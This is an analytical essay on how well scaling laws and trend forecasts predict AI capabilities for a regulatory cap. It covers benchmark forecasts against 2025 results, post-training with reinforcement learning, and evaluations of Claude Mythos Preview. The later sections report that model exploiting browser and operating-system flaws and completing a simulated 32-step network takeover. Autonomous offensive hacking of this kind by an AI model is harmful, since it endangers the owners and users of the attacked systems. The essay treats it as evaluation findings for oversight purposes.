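The forecasts build on *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which fitted scaling laws to models that other people had already trained. An ordinary scaling law needs several models trained with the same recipe, and most public families have only three to five sizes, so the paper combined 77 models from 21 families. Some families get much more ability from the same computation than others, so the models can't share one curve against computation. The paper proposed that they share a curve against ability instead.

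To measure ability, they took the models' scores on standard tests such as MMLU and HumanEval and looked for the weighted combination that best accounts for the differences between models. This technique is called principal component analysis. The first combination, PC-1, is roughly an average of all the tests and explains nearly 80 percent of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasise reasoning and programming, brings the total to about 97 percent. In simplified form, with a single ability score S, the law is

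S = θ·log(C) + ν

log(Acc/(1 − Acc)) = β·S + α

where C is training computation and Acc is accuracy on the task to be predicted. The constants θ and ν differ between families, while β and α are the same for every family but differ between tasks. Suppose one family reaches an ability score of 2 with 10²³ operations and another needs 10²⁴. The second equation predicts the same accuracy for both models.

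Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to weaker models and predicted the performance of stronger ones. Their method worked well on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and much better than a forecast from computation. They suggest that some jumps look abrupt only because earlier studies plotted so few models that a steep but smooth curve looked like a sudden break. On two collections of agent tasks, they predicted GPT-4's score accurately from models that did considerably worse. The predictions they registered in May 2024 also held up on models released over the next few months, including Llama 3.1 405B.

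This method is hard to use for a capability cap because a model must exist before anyone can test it to find its ability score. Within a known family, training compute could replace the tests, but a new training recipe has its own θ and ν. The method may be more useful during training, when a developer could run cheap standard tests on a checkpoint to estimate how good an agent it would make, although Ruan and colleagues tried this only on finished models.

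### Six ways to predict the best score

Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods. Each starts from either training computation or release date, and predicts a test score directly, through PC-1, or through a Chatbot Arena rating. Chatbot Arena is a website where people pick the better of two models' answers, and it turns their choices into Elo ratings like those used in chess. If one model is rated 100 points above another, people are expected to prefer its answers about 64 percent of the time.

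A release date doesn't make a model capable, but it stands in for both the growth of computation and the improvement of algorithms. The method they eventually used has two steps:

Elo = c·date + d

score = 1/(1 + e^(−(k·Elo + f)))

They fitted the first line only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. They fitted the S-shaped curve in the second step to all models, because they expected the relation between rating and score to be the same for weak and strong models.

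To check the methods, Apollo Research took 38 models with published scores on six tests and sorted them by release date into four groups. They predicted the scores in each later group by fitting each method to all the groups before it. The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points (the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses).

| Intermediate step | From computation | From release date |
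|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues chose the second most accurate combination, release date and Chatbot Arena rating, because almost every frontier model has a public rating but many lack comparable test scores. Their real forecasts will probably be off by more than the 9.5 points measured in the backtest, because some backtest periods lasted only two months, while the forecasts for January 2026 looked about a year ahead.

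### The forecasts for January 2026

Apollo Research forecast scores on three agent tests. SWE-Bench Verified contains 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, and Cybench contains 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench contains seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means the result is as good as the code the agent starts with, and 1 means it matches the level of a human expert.

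Elicitation makes a large difference on such tests. Pimpale and colleagues gave 17 models a simple setup of two command shells and a file editor, with at most 50 messages per task. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-Bench Verified with this setup, while the best public software built around the same model solved 62 percent. The researchers therefore made a low-elicitation forecast from their own results and a high-elicitation forecast that also used the best results on public leaderboards. For RE-Bench they had only METR's scores, which METR had obtained with little effort at elicitation.

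Apollo Research predicted scores of 54 percent on SWE-Bench Verified with low elicitation and 87 percent with high elicitation. It predicted 55 and 66 percent on Cybench, and 0.73 on RE-Bench. It attributes the narrow gap on Cybench to how little work anyone had put into getting good scores on it. In its summary of the paper, Apollo says some team members thought the forecasts were too conservative because nearly all the data came from models older than the new reasoning models.

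### Two forecasts too low and one too high

In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research organisation Epoch AI collected the best scores published by the end of 2025.

| Test | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | High forecast 6 points too high |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | High forecast 16 points too low |
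| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 | Low forecast 0.40 too low |

The best published scores are a fair test only of the high-elicitation forecasts. *AI in 2025*, a review from the research group FAR.AI, has the nearest comparison for low elicitation. It reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both reached 74 percent on SWE-bench late in the year. If those scores came from a simple setup, the low-elicitation forecast was about 20 points too low. Even then, the comparison is imperfect, because reasoning models do much more computation while answering than the models behind the forecast did.

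We can also express the errors as time. Because the rating rises linearly with the date, so do the log-odds of success, log(score/(1 − score)). Pimpale and colleagues expected Cybench scores to rise from 66 percent in January 2026 to 90 percent around December, so their curve passes 82 percent in about July. The best agents reached 82 percent at least six months before that. On SWE-Bench Verified they expected 90 percent around March 2026, and by the same calculation progress was roughly three months late. On RE-Bench, where the curve levels off at 1.67, the score of 1.13 came almost a year and a half early. These figures are rough because the published dates are medians from repeated fits and don't lie exactly on the main curve.

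Gemini 3 Pro's RE-Bench score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks, which is another reason the size of the miss is uncertain. Even if the model had scored zero on the other two, its average would have been 0.81, still above the forecast. It would have needed an average of at least 0.68 on those two to match the expert level overall. Pimpale and colleagues had expected an agent to reach that level around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval spans almost eight years, so it was likely to contain the actual date but is not much help in planning.

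Faulty problems may have held scores down on SWE-Bench Verified. The forecasting curve assumes that a perfect agent would score 100 percent, but if more than 13 percent of the problems were faulty, the forecast score of 87 percent might have been out of reach for any agent. Epoch AI cites analyses that put the share of faulty problems between 5 and 10 percent, and doubts that they capped scores at about 80 percent. All the models Epoch AI had run on the test had together solved 87 percent of the problems, so a single model would have had to solve as many problems as all of them combined to match the forecast.

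Cybench is small, so the 16-point error amounts to only six or seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues' explanation for their narrow gap may also explain why the forecast was low. If nobody has tried hard to elicit an ability, early scores understate it, and later scores rise partly because people try harder. This kind of error is worrying for a cap on hacking ability, because the models may already have been more capable than the trend suggested.

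### What human forecasters expected

Epoch AI was mainly assessing a survey in which 421 people forecast the same scores for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Test | Pimpale and colleagues | Median survey forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
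| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 (low elicitation) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two tests, the survey forecasts had nearly the same errors as the fitted curves. Some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these would attract scrutiny. The survey forecasts were very close on RE-Bench and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, where respondents predicted 40 percent and the best model reached 40.7. Some respondents also had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record on SWE-Bench Verified from 55 to about 72 percent.

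Expecting fast progress helped forecasters more on some tests than on others. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that three of its staff did particularly well on Cybench compared with other respondents. One did worst on SWE-Bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, in each case because they predicted too much progress. *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid AI development, also predicted that the best SWE-Bench Verified score would reach 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5 percent, according to the group's later review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

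A panel with more established experts made a much larger error in the other direction. For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and people with strong forecasting records in November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast.

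A reader commented on the report that this result came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that can typically solve 14 percent of such problems would solve five or more out of 15 about 5 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of several such models would do so is higher, and the record is the best model's score. But the Forecasting Research Institute had earlier found that experts and skilled forecasters also underestimated progress on three other tests, including MATH and MMLU.

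### Unequal ability from equal computation

A regulator can't use a date to predict what a developer will produce from a given amount of computation. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* by studying how widely scores vary among models whose base models were trained with similar amounts of computation. They combined about 5,000 existing test results with 2,400 new ones, mostly for open models that many groups had post-trained.

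Instead of fitting an average, they estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98 percent of models with a given amount of pretraining computation fail to exceed. The boundary follows an S-shaped curve:

q(C) = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + b·log₁₀C)))

Here y₀ is the score at very low computation, L is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. The fitting method penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, which places the curve near the top of the scores. At 10²⁴ operations, this estimated boundary is 83 percent on an instruction-following test, 56 percent on MMLU-Pro and 54 percent on the hardest problems in MATH.

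This boundary suits a cap on computation better than an average would, because the cap has to allow for the most capable model that someone might build under it. The boundary was also fairly stable on four of the six tests. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, usually about three months later. On those four tests, between 0 and 4 percent of the new models were above the boundary, compared with the intended 2 percent.

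On the hardest MATH problems, however, the boundary rose over time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that for models with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3 percent at the start of their 2022–2026 data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to 52 percent. These comparisons hold model size constant but not computation, and later models of the same size may have trained on much more text. But the boundary at a fixed amount of computation also rose on the maths problems, where better post-training, including reinforcement learning, can improve scores a great deal. A computation limit based on the early models would therefore soon have allowed more capable models than intended.

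Individual models can score far outside the usual range. Among models built from the same pretrained weights, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, one scored 83 percent on BIG-Bench Hard and 48 percent on the hardest MATH problems, while the next-best scores were 36 and 8 percent. The top model has "Benchmaxx" in its name, a slang term for tuning a model to do well on tests. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such isolated results may reflect overfitting or leaked test questions, but they didn't establish the cause in this case. The cause matters to a regulator because a model that has memorised answers is much less dangerous than one that has learned the skill.

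Even with a stable boundary, the risk grows with the number of developers, as it does with the number of runs. If 50 developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of exceeding the boundary, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. Zhang and colleagues checked later models only within the range of computation that earlier ones had covered, so their results don't show whether the boundary holds for a run larger than any before it, which is the case that matters most for a cap on frontier models.

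### Using a trend to judge a training run

Pimpale and colleagues' method gives the same forecast for every frontier model released on a given day. The forecast doesn't change if a developer uses ten times as much computation or switches to worse data.

Apollo Research's own results show that release date predicts an individual model's test scores poorly. The researchers fitted a curve from each measure to test scores and checked it on all the later models, not just the best ones. The typical error was 14.6 points for release date, 10.2 for computation, 8.0 for the Chatbot Arena rating and 6.8 for PC-1. A developer can get the two most accurate measures, the Arena rating and PC-1, only by testing the finished model.

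A model's Chatbot Arena rating doesn't determine its agent score either. These four models had similar ratings, and Pimpale and colleagues tested them with the same simple tools.

| Model | Rating | SWE-Bench Verified | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1285 | 21% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1284 | 33% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1274 | 8% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1268 | 27% | 15% |

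GPT-4o mini had a slightly higher Chatbot Arena rating than the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but solved less than a third as many software problems. People in Chatbot Arena judge answers in conversation, and a model can be good at that without being a good agent. A regulator that used the rating to enforce a cap of 20 percent on SWE-Bench Verified could not have told that GPT-4o mini was well under the cap and the other three models were over it.

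When a company uses a trend to decide when its safeguards must be ready, an error in the predicted date matters more than an error in the predicted score. A company that had planned to finish its cyber safeguards by the date the forecast curve for Cybench reached 82 percent would have finished them at least six months late.

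## Reasoning models: gains that came after pretraining

Apollo Research based its forecasts almost entirely on models that came before reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and o3 followed. Their gains came from a large stage of reinforcement learning after pretraining. This complicates a capability cap, because a developer can predict the capabilities of the base model (the model at the end of pretraining) perfectly and still not know what the finished model will be able to do.

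### How the training works

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical recipe. The model receives 48 maths problems at a time and writes 16 solutions to each, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per solution. A program scores each final answer +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The training process then compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the average is −0.5, so each correct solution is 1.5 above average and each wrong one is 0.5 below. The process adjusts the model's weights to make the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Because the program checks only the answer, any line of reasoning that tends to end in a correct answer becomes more common.

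If all 16 solutions are correct, or all are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, about 98 percent of groups of 16 give no signal. The gain therefore depends on which problems the base model can already solve occasionally.

A forecast of pretraining loss can't account for the gain from reinforcement learning, because developers measure that loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins. Two products built from the same base model therefore have the same pretraining loss, even though their scores can be very different.

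Counting the extra computation doesn't help much to predict these gains either. According to Khatri and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with reinforcement learning using only 3.75 percent as much computation as pretraining. In a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, that much extra computation lowers the part of the loss above the floor by about 0.2 percent.

### Scores before and after

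o3 raised the SWE-Bench Verified record from 55 to about 72 percent, but the two scores come from different systems, so other improvements may account for some of the gain.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, made a cleaner comparison by testing one base model before and after reinforcement learning. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 maths problems. On BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection, the model's success rate per attempt rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent. The share of BoxNet problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent.

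After training on the same maths problems, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT had a lower success rate per attempt on BoxNet, although it too solved more of the BoxNet problems within 1,024 attempts. The two models' scores also moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside maths. A developer therefore can't add the gain measured on one base model to the forecast for another.

### What OpenAI knew in 2023

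OpenAI had some warning of what reasoning models would do. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that a research project called RLSlow produced the results in mid-2023 that first gave OpenAI confidence it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetime. The results came a few months after OpenAI published its GPT-4 forecasts and more than a year before it previewed o1.

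Pachocki wrote this account three years later, and it contains no scores. Confidence that a method will scale is also much less specific than a forecast of o1's or o3's scores. He adds that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. So anyone who extrapolated from pretraining mispredicted o1 and o3, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's own forecasts were also wrong.

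For more than a year, a regulator with every loss curve OpenAI had produced would still have had no reason to expect o1. The regulator would also have needed the results of RLSlow. Once the method worked, OpenAI could scale it quickly. According to Khatri and colleagues, o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning computation as o1.

### Looking for the gain in the base model

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities or mostly makes them more reliable at tasks they could already do occasionally. If it only made them more reliable, a developer could sample a base model thousands of times to see in advance what training would bring out.

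Much of the evidence from maths fits that view. Cheng and colleagues most often found that reinforcement learning raised the success rate per attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. BoxNet is a counterexample. The base model solved 34 percent of the problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, and a tester who treated that as the limit would have underestimated the trained model by 17 points.

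Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies that Qwen used on 240 questions before and after training. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 percent of the trained model's responses followed a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. This is weak evidence that the strategies were new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

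*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring, before reinforcement learning begins, how often the base model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. In experiments with three small language models on artificial tasks, some models performed every step reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples showing how to combine the steps then made large gains possible. For a dangerous skill made up of steps a model can already perform, a small addition to the training data could therefore determine whether reinforcement learning produces a large gain or none.

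Pretraining loss is a more useful predictor of performance after reinforcement learning when researchers keep the reinforcement-learning method the same. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then on examples of reasoning, and finally on chess puzzles using reinforcement learning. They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss predicted the final puzzle score well for a given amount of reinforcement-learning computation. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster. They saw a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

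Loss can predict the gain once somebody has applied the same method to several other models and fitted the relation, which qualifies the claim that it cannot. No such runs existed before RLSlow.

Similar work has begun on coding agents. *Before They Can Solve* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and two universities, uses successful attempts by finished agents to test base models that can't yet use tools reliably. It reports that its three tests ranked ten base models in close agreement with the SWE-Bench Verified scores of their post-trained versions. Like the rankings by Patel and colleagues, this ranking can't show whether a model will end up above a cap.

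### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth

Some very large pretraining runs disappointed people. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that GPT-4.5 was probably meant to be GPT-5, which many people had expected as early as November 2023. The online notes *GPT-4.5* quote OpenAI staff as saying they were "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to train across several computing clusters. The 10x refers to the scale of the run, and the quotation contains no forecast of a test score. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 times the price of GPT-4o.

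The evidence that GPT-4.5 disappointed OpenAI itself is second-hand. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster".

There is also evidence that GPT-4.5 performed about as well as its pretraining would predict. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and used it to estimate how well a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining computation should perform. GPT-4.5 was on or above the trend. The estimate assumes that OpenAI's models improve with computation at about the same rate as Meta's, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. If the estimate is roughly right, a forecast based on pretraining could have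 been accurate even though GPT-4.5 fell short of people's hopes and of its competitors.

There is less evidence about Behemoth, which Meta announced as the largest Llama 4 model. Meta released only the smaller Scout and Maverick. Epoch AI writes in a note to its article that models like Behemoth took more than three times as much computation to train as GPT-4 without clearly outperforming the best models from competing laboratories. Meta seems to have published no advance forecast of Behemoth's scores, so this too shows only that the model compared poorly with its rivals. A company can predict its own model's score correctly and still be disappointed because its rivals have found a better method.

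### GPT-5 with less computation

Reasoning methods gave developers a better way to improve models than scaling up pretraining. Transformer notes that each earlier GPT generation had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, counting only the final training run. Developers had typically used about a hundred times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. After reasoning methods appeared around September 2024, tripling post-training computation became at least as useful as tripling pretraining computation.

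In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments, and that OpenAI was under pressure from competitors such as Anthropic. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could. A forecast based on total training computation would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. A cap on computation set just below GPT-4.5's level might also have forbidden GPT-4.5 while allowing GPT-5.

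Epoch AI expected this period to be short. It cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1 percent of pretraining computation would match pretraining in eight months, and scaling it further would then be as expensive as scaling pretraining.

### Extrapolating a reinforcement-learning run

Khatri and colleagues tried to make this stage as predictable as pretraining. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and fitted this S-shaped curve:

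R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems, C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited computation. C_mid is the computation that produces half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. Two training methods can have the same ceiling but need very different amounts of computation to approach it.

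They tested the curve on an 8-billion-parameter model and on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. For each model, they fitted the curve to the early part of the run and extended it to the end. The last two columns of the table follow from the constants they published.

| Model | GPU-hours used for the fit | GPU-hours at the end | Fitted ceiling | Share of total gain at end of fit | Share at end of run |
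|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 50,000 | 100,000 | 64.5% | 93% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 71% | 90% | 98% |

The smaller model's score levelled off near 65 percent, very close to the forecast. Three runs of a shorter experiment gave ceilings that varied by at most 1.5 points, so Khatri and colleagues suggest an error margin of 2 points. The forecast depended heavily on the choice of formula, since a power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100 percent, or 74 percent when they left out more of the early results.

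But there was little improvement left to predict. By the end of the fit, the smaller model already had 93 percent of its eventual gain. Whatever its starting score, its fitted curve rises by at most about 3 points over the remaining 50,000 GPU-hours, and Scout's rises by at most about 6 points over its extension. The close match is good evidence that training stayed stable and brought no late jump. It is much weaker evidence that a developer could forecast the steep part of the curve, where a model might cross a cap.

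The ceiling also depends on details of the recipe. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of an early version from 52 to 61 percent. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once all the improvements were combined. In the final recipe, allowing longer solutions raised the ceiling from 61 to 64.5 percent. A developer who used the 2-point margin and then made the precision change could have exceeded its forecast by 9 points.

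The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME, a separate maths competition, also followed a steady trend, but the researchers leave open how well such forecasts carry over to other tests.

### Successors in 2026

Cheng and colleagues examined that question by extending two Qwen runs to nearly twice the computation they had used for fitting. They compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler straight line, where every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. In the extension, the model trained only on maths followed the straight line more closely, while the one trained on maths and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for maths but much less so for coding and planning.

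A developer can't know in advance which formula will predict better. Under a cap, using the higher forecast would be prudent, because a curve that levels off too early underestimates later gains. Shen and colleagues used the straight-line law for their chess models because, they argue, only a run long enough to level off can reliably show where the ceiling is.

Longer extrapolations have worked in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted the results of training runs up to a hundred times larger for agents playing two games, Starpilot and Craftax. Elo ratings were much easier to predict than average game scores. Nobody has shown that extrapolating this far works for a language model learning to reason.

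Meta reports that reinforcement learning produced "smooth, predictable gains" in Muse Spark, its April 2026 successor to Llama 4. It says scores on the training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of training steps, but this alone doesn't show how well Meta could predict scores on other tests. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta plans to follow a "scaling ladder", using each generation to validate the last before it trains a larger model. Meta also says it can match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation, so a forecast fitted to the Llama 4 recipe would already be out of date.

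### Fixing the post-training plan in advance

To forecast a finished model's capabilities, a developer has to settle the post-training plan as well as the pretraining plan. The post-training plan has to specify the problems, rewards, reasoning length, training method and amount of computation. It also has to include smaller choices, such as the penalty on excessive reasoning that *Life After Llama* describes in Meta's training of Muse Spark. The developer can then put smaller models through the same stages and fit a relation like the one Shen and colleagues found.

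Khatri and colleagues' method can't replace this step, because it needs results from the early part of the run it predicts. It suits a developer who tests checkpoints and wants to know how much longer training can safely continue. If the early results already exceed the cap, the forecast comes too late to keep the model under it.

Approving a base model once is also not enough, because the developer keeps the weights and can apply a new post-training method to them years later. A cap would have to require a new forecast each time.

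Forecasts of this kind don't cover methods that nobody has invented yet. Suppose a model needs 100 units of computation to reach the cap through pretraining alone. If a new method cuts the pretraining needed by a factor of ten, as Epoch AI roughly estimates for reasoning, a model pretrained with 10 units reaches the cap. To guard against this, a developer would have had to stay below 10 units from the start. In early 2023, a developer could not have justified that margin from records of past forecasting errors, because every model in them predated reasoning methods.

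## Claude Mythos Preview: cyber skills above the trend

A model can pick up skills that weren't part of its developer's post-training plan. Anthropic says this happened with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it announced on 7 April 2026. Because the model was so good at hacking, Anthropic gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Later tests put the model's hacking skills well above the trend, while outside estimates put its general ability close to the trend.

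### Skills that Anthropic did not train for

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to do something the program should prevent. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. They write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and call the skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

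Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control another 29 times. In a second test, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

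The Firefox test mostly measured how reliably Mythos Preview could exploit a few good targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, reports that almost every successful run in its version of the test used the same two flaws. That version also left out the browser's sandbox, which normally confines an attacker who has broken in. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models, and it exploited four different flaws in all, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

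Anthropic seems to have published no forecast of these skills from before training. The closest thing is a remark in the system card that early signs during training suggested the model would have very strong general capabilities, but the remark contains no numbers and doesn't mention hacking. These signs worried Anthropic enough that it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before letting staff use an early version widely on 24 February.

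Carlini and colleagues also recall that a month earlier Anthropic had called Opus 4.6 far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That statement described only Opus 4.6, so it was not a failed prediction about Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff already had an early version of Mythos Preview by then.

### The UK institute's cyber trend

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. AISI estimates that this is 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. The tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering. AISI timed experts on over a third of them and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

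In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. A 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes in a year at the first rate and to 94 minutes at the second. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded both" trends. AISI doesn't know whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

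The test also has too few long tasks to measure how far above the trend the model's cyber skills are. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If it could solve only 80 percent of tasks this long, it would still have a 26 percent chance of getting all six, so the result can't distinguish a horizon of 8 hours from one of several days. If it could solve only half of them, the chance would be under 2 percent, so the model was almost certainly very good at long tasks of this kind.

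AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep models from different years comparable. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The earlier trend doesn't depend on any one model, since the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. But two estimates made three months apart, both before Mythos Preview appeared, differed by a factor of 1.7.

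### An attack in 32 steps

AISI also built a more realistic test called The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. Opus 4.6, the next-best model at the time, completed 16 steps on average.

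Opus 4.6 had already come close, reaching step 28 in its best attempt, as the blog post *How good is Mythos?* points out. Because every step has to succeed, a moderate gain in the average number of steps completed can raise the number of complete attacks from none to several.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. The increase from the earlier checkpoint's 3 successes to 6 is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If the nine successes were spread randomly across the two checkpoints' twenty attempts, the newer one would get six or more about 18 percent of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second, harder range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had finished that range before.

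This result is awkward for a capability cap because the improvement came without a new product name or announcement. A regulator who had tested the first checkpoint would have had an outdated result for a model still called Mythos Preview.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a real target, because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is actively defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

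### The argument that the model was close to trend

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people read far too much into Mythos Preview's results. He was responding to the alarm caused when METR added the model to its chart of time horizons for software tasks.

Marcus notes that the chart counts a task length as achieved if the model succeeds half the time. Mythos Preview may be near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure at that success rate, but it is far from the limit at 80 or 95 percent. The chart covers only software, so it doesn't show whether the model can do most other things that take people 16 hours. He thinks much of the recent progress comes from adding tools such as code interpreters and verification software, which work best in fields like coding and maths where a computer can check the answer. He warns against extending the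 curve because very few things that double keep doubling. He also cites a graph by the writer Ramez Naam to argue that Mythos Preview is not far off trend on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Several of these points are right about general intelligence but offer little reassurance about hacking. AISI's cyber horizon already uses an 80 percent standard, and an attacker who can retry needs less than that. An attack also does the same harm whether the skill came from a larger network or from better tools around it.

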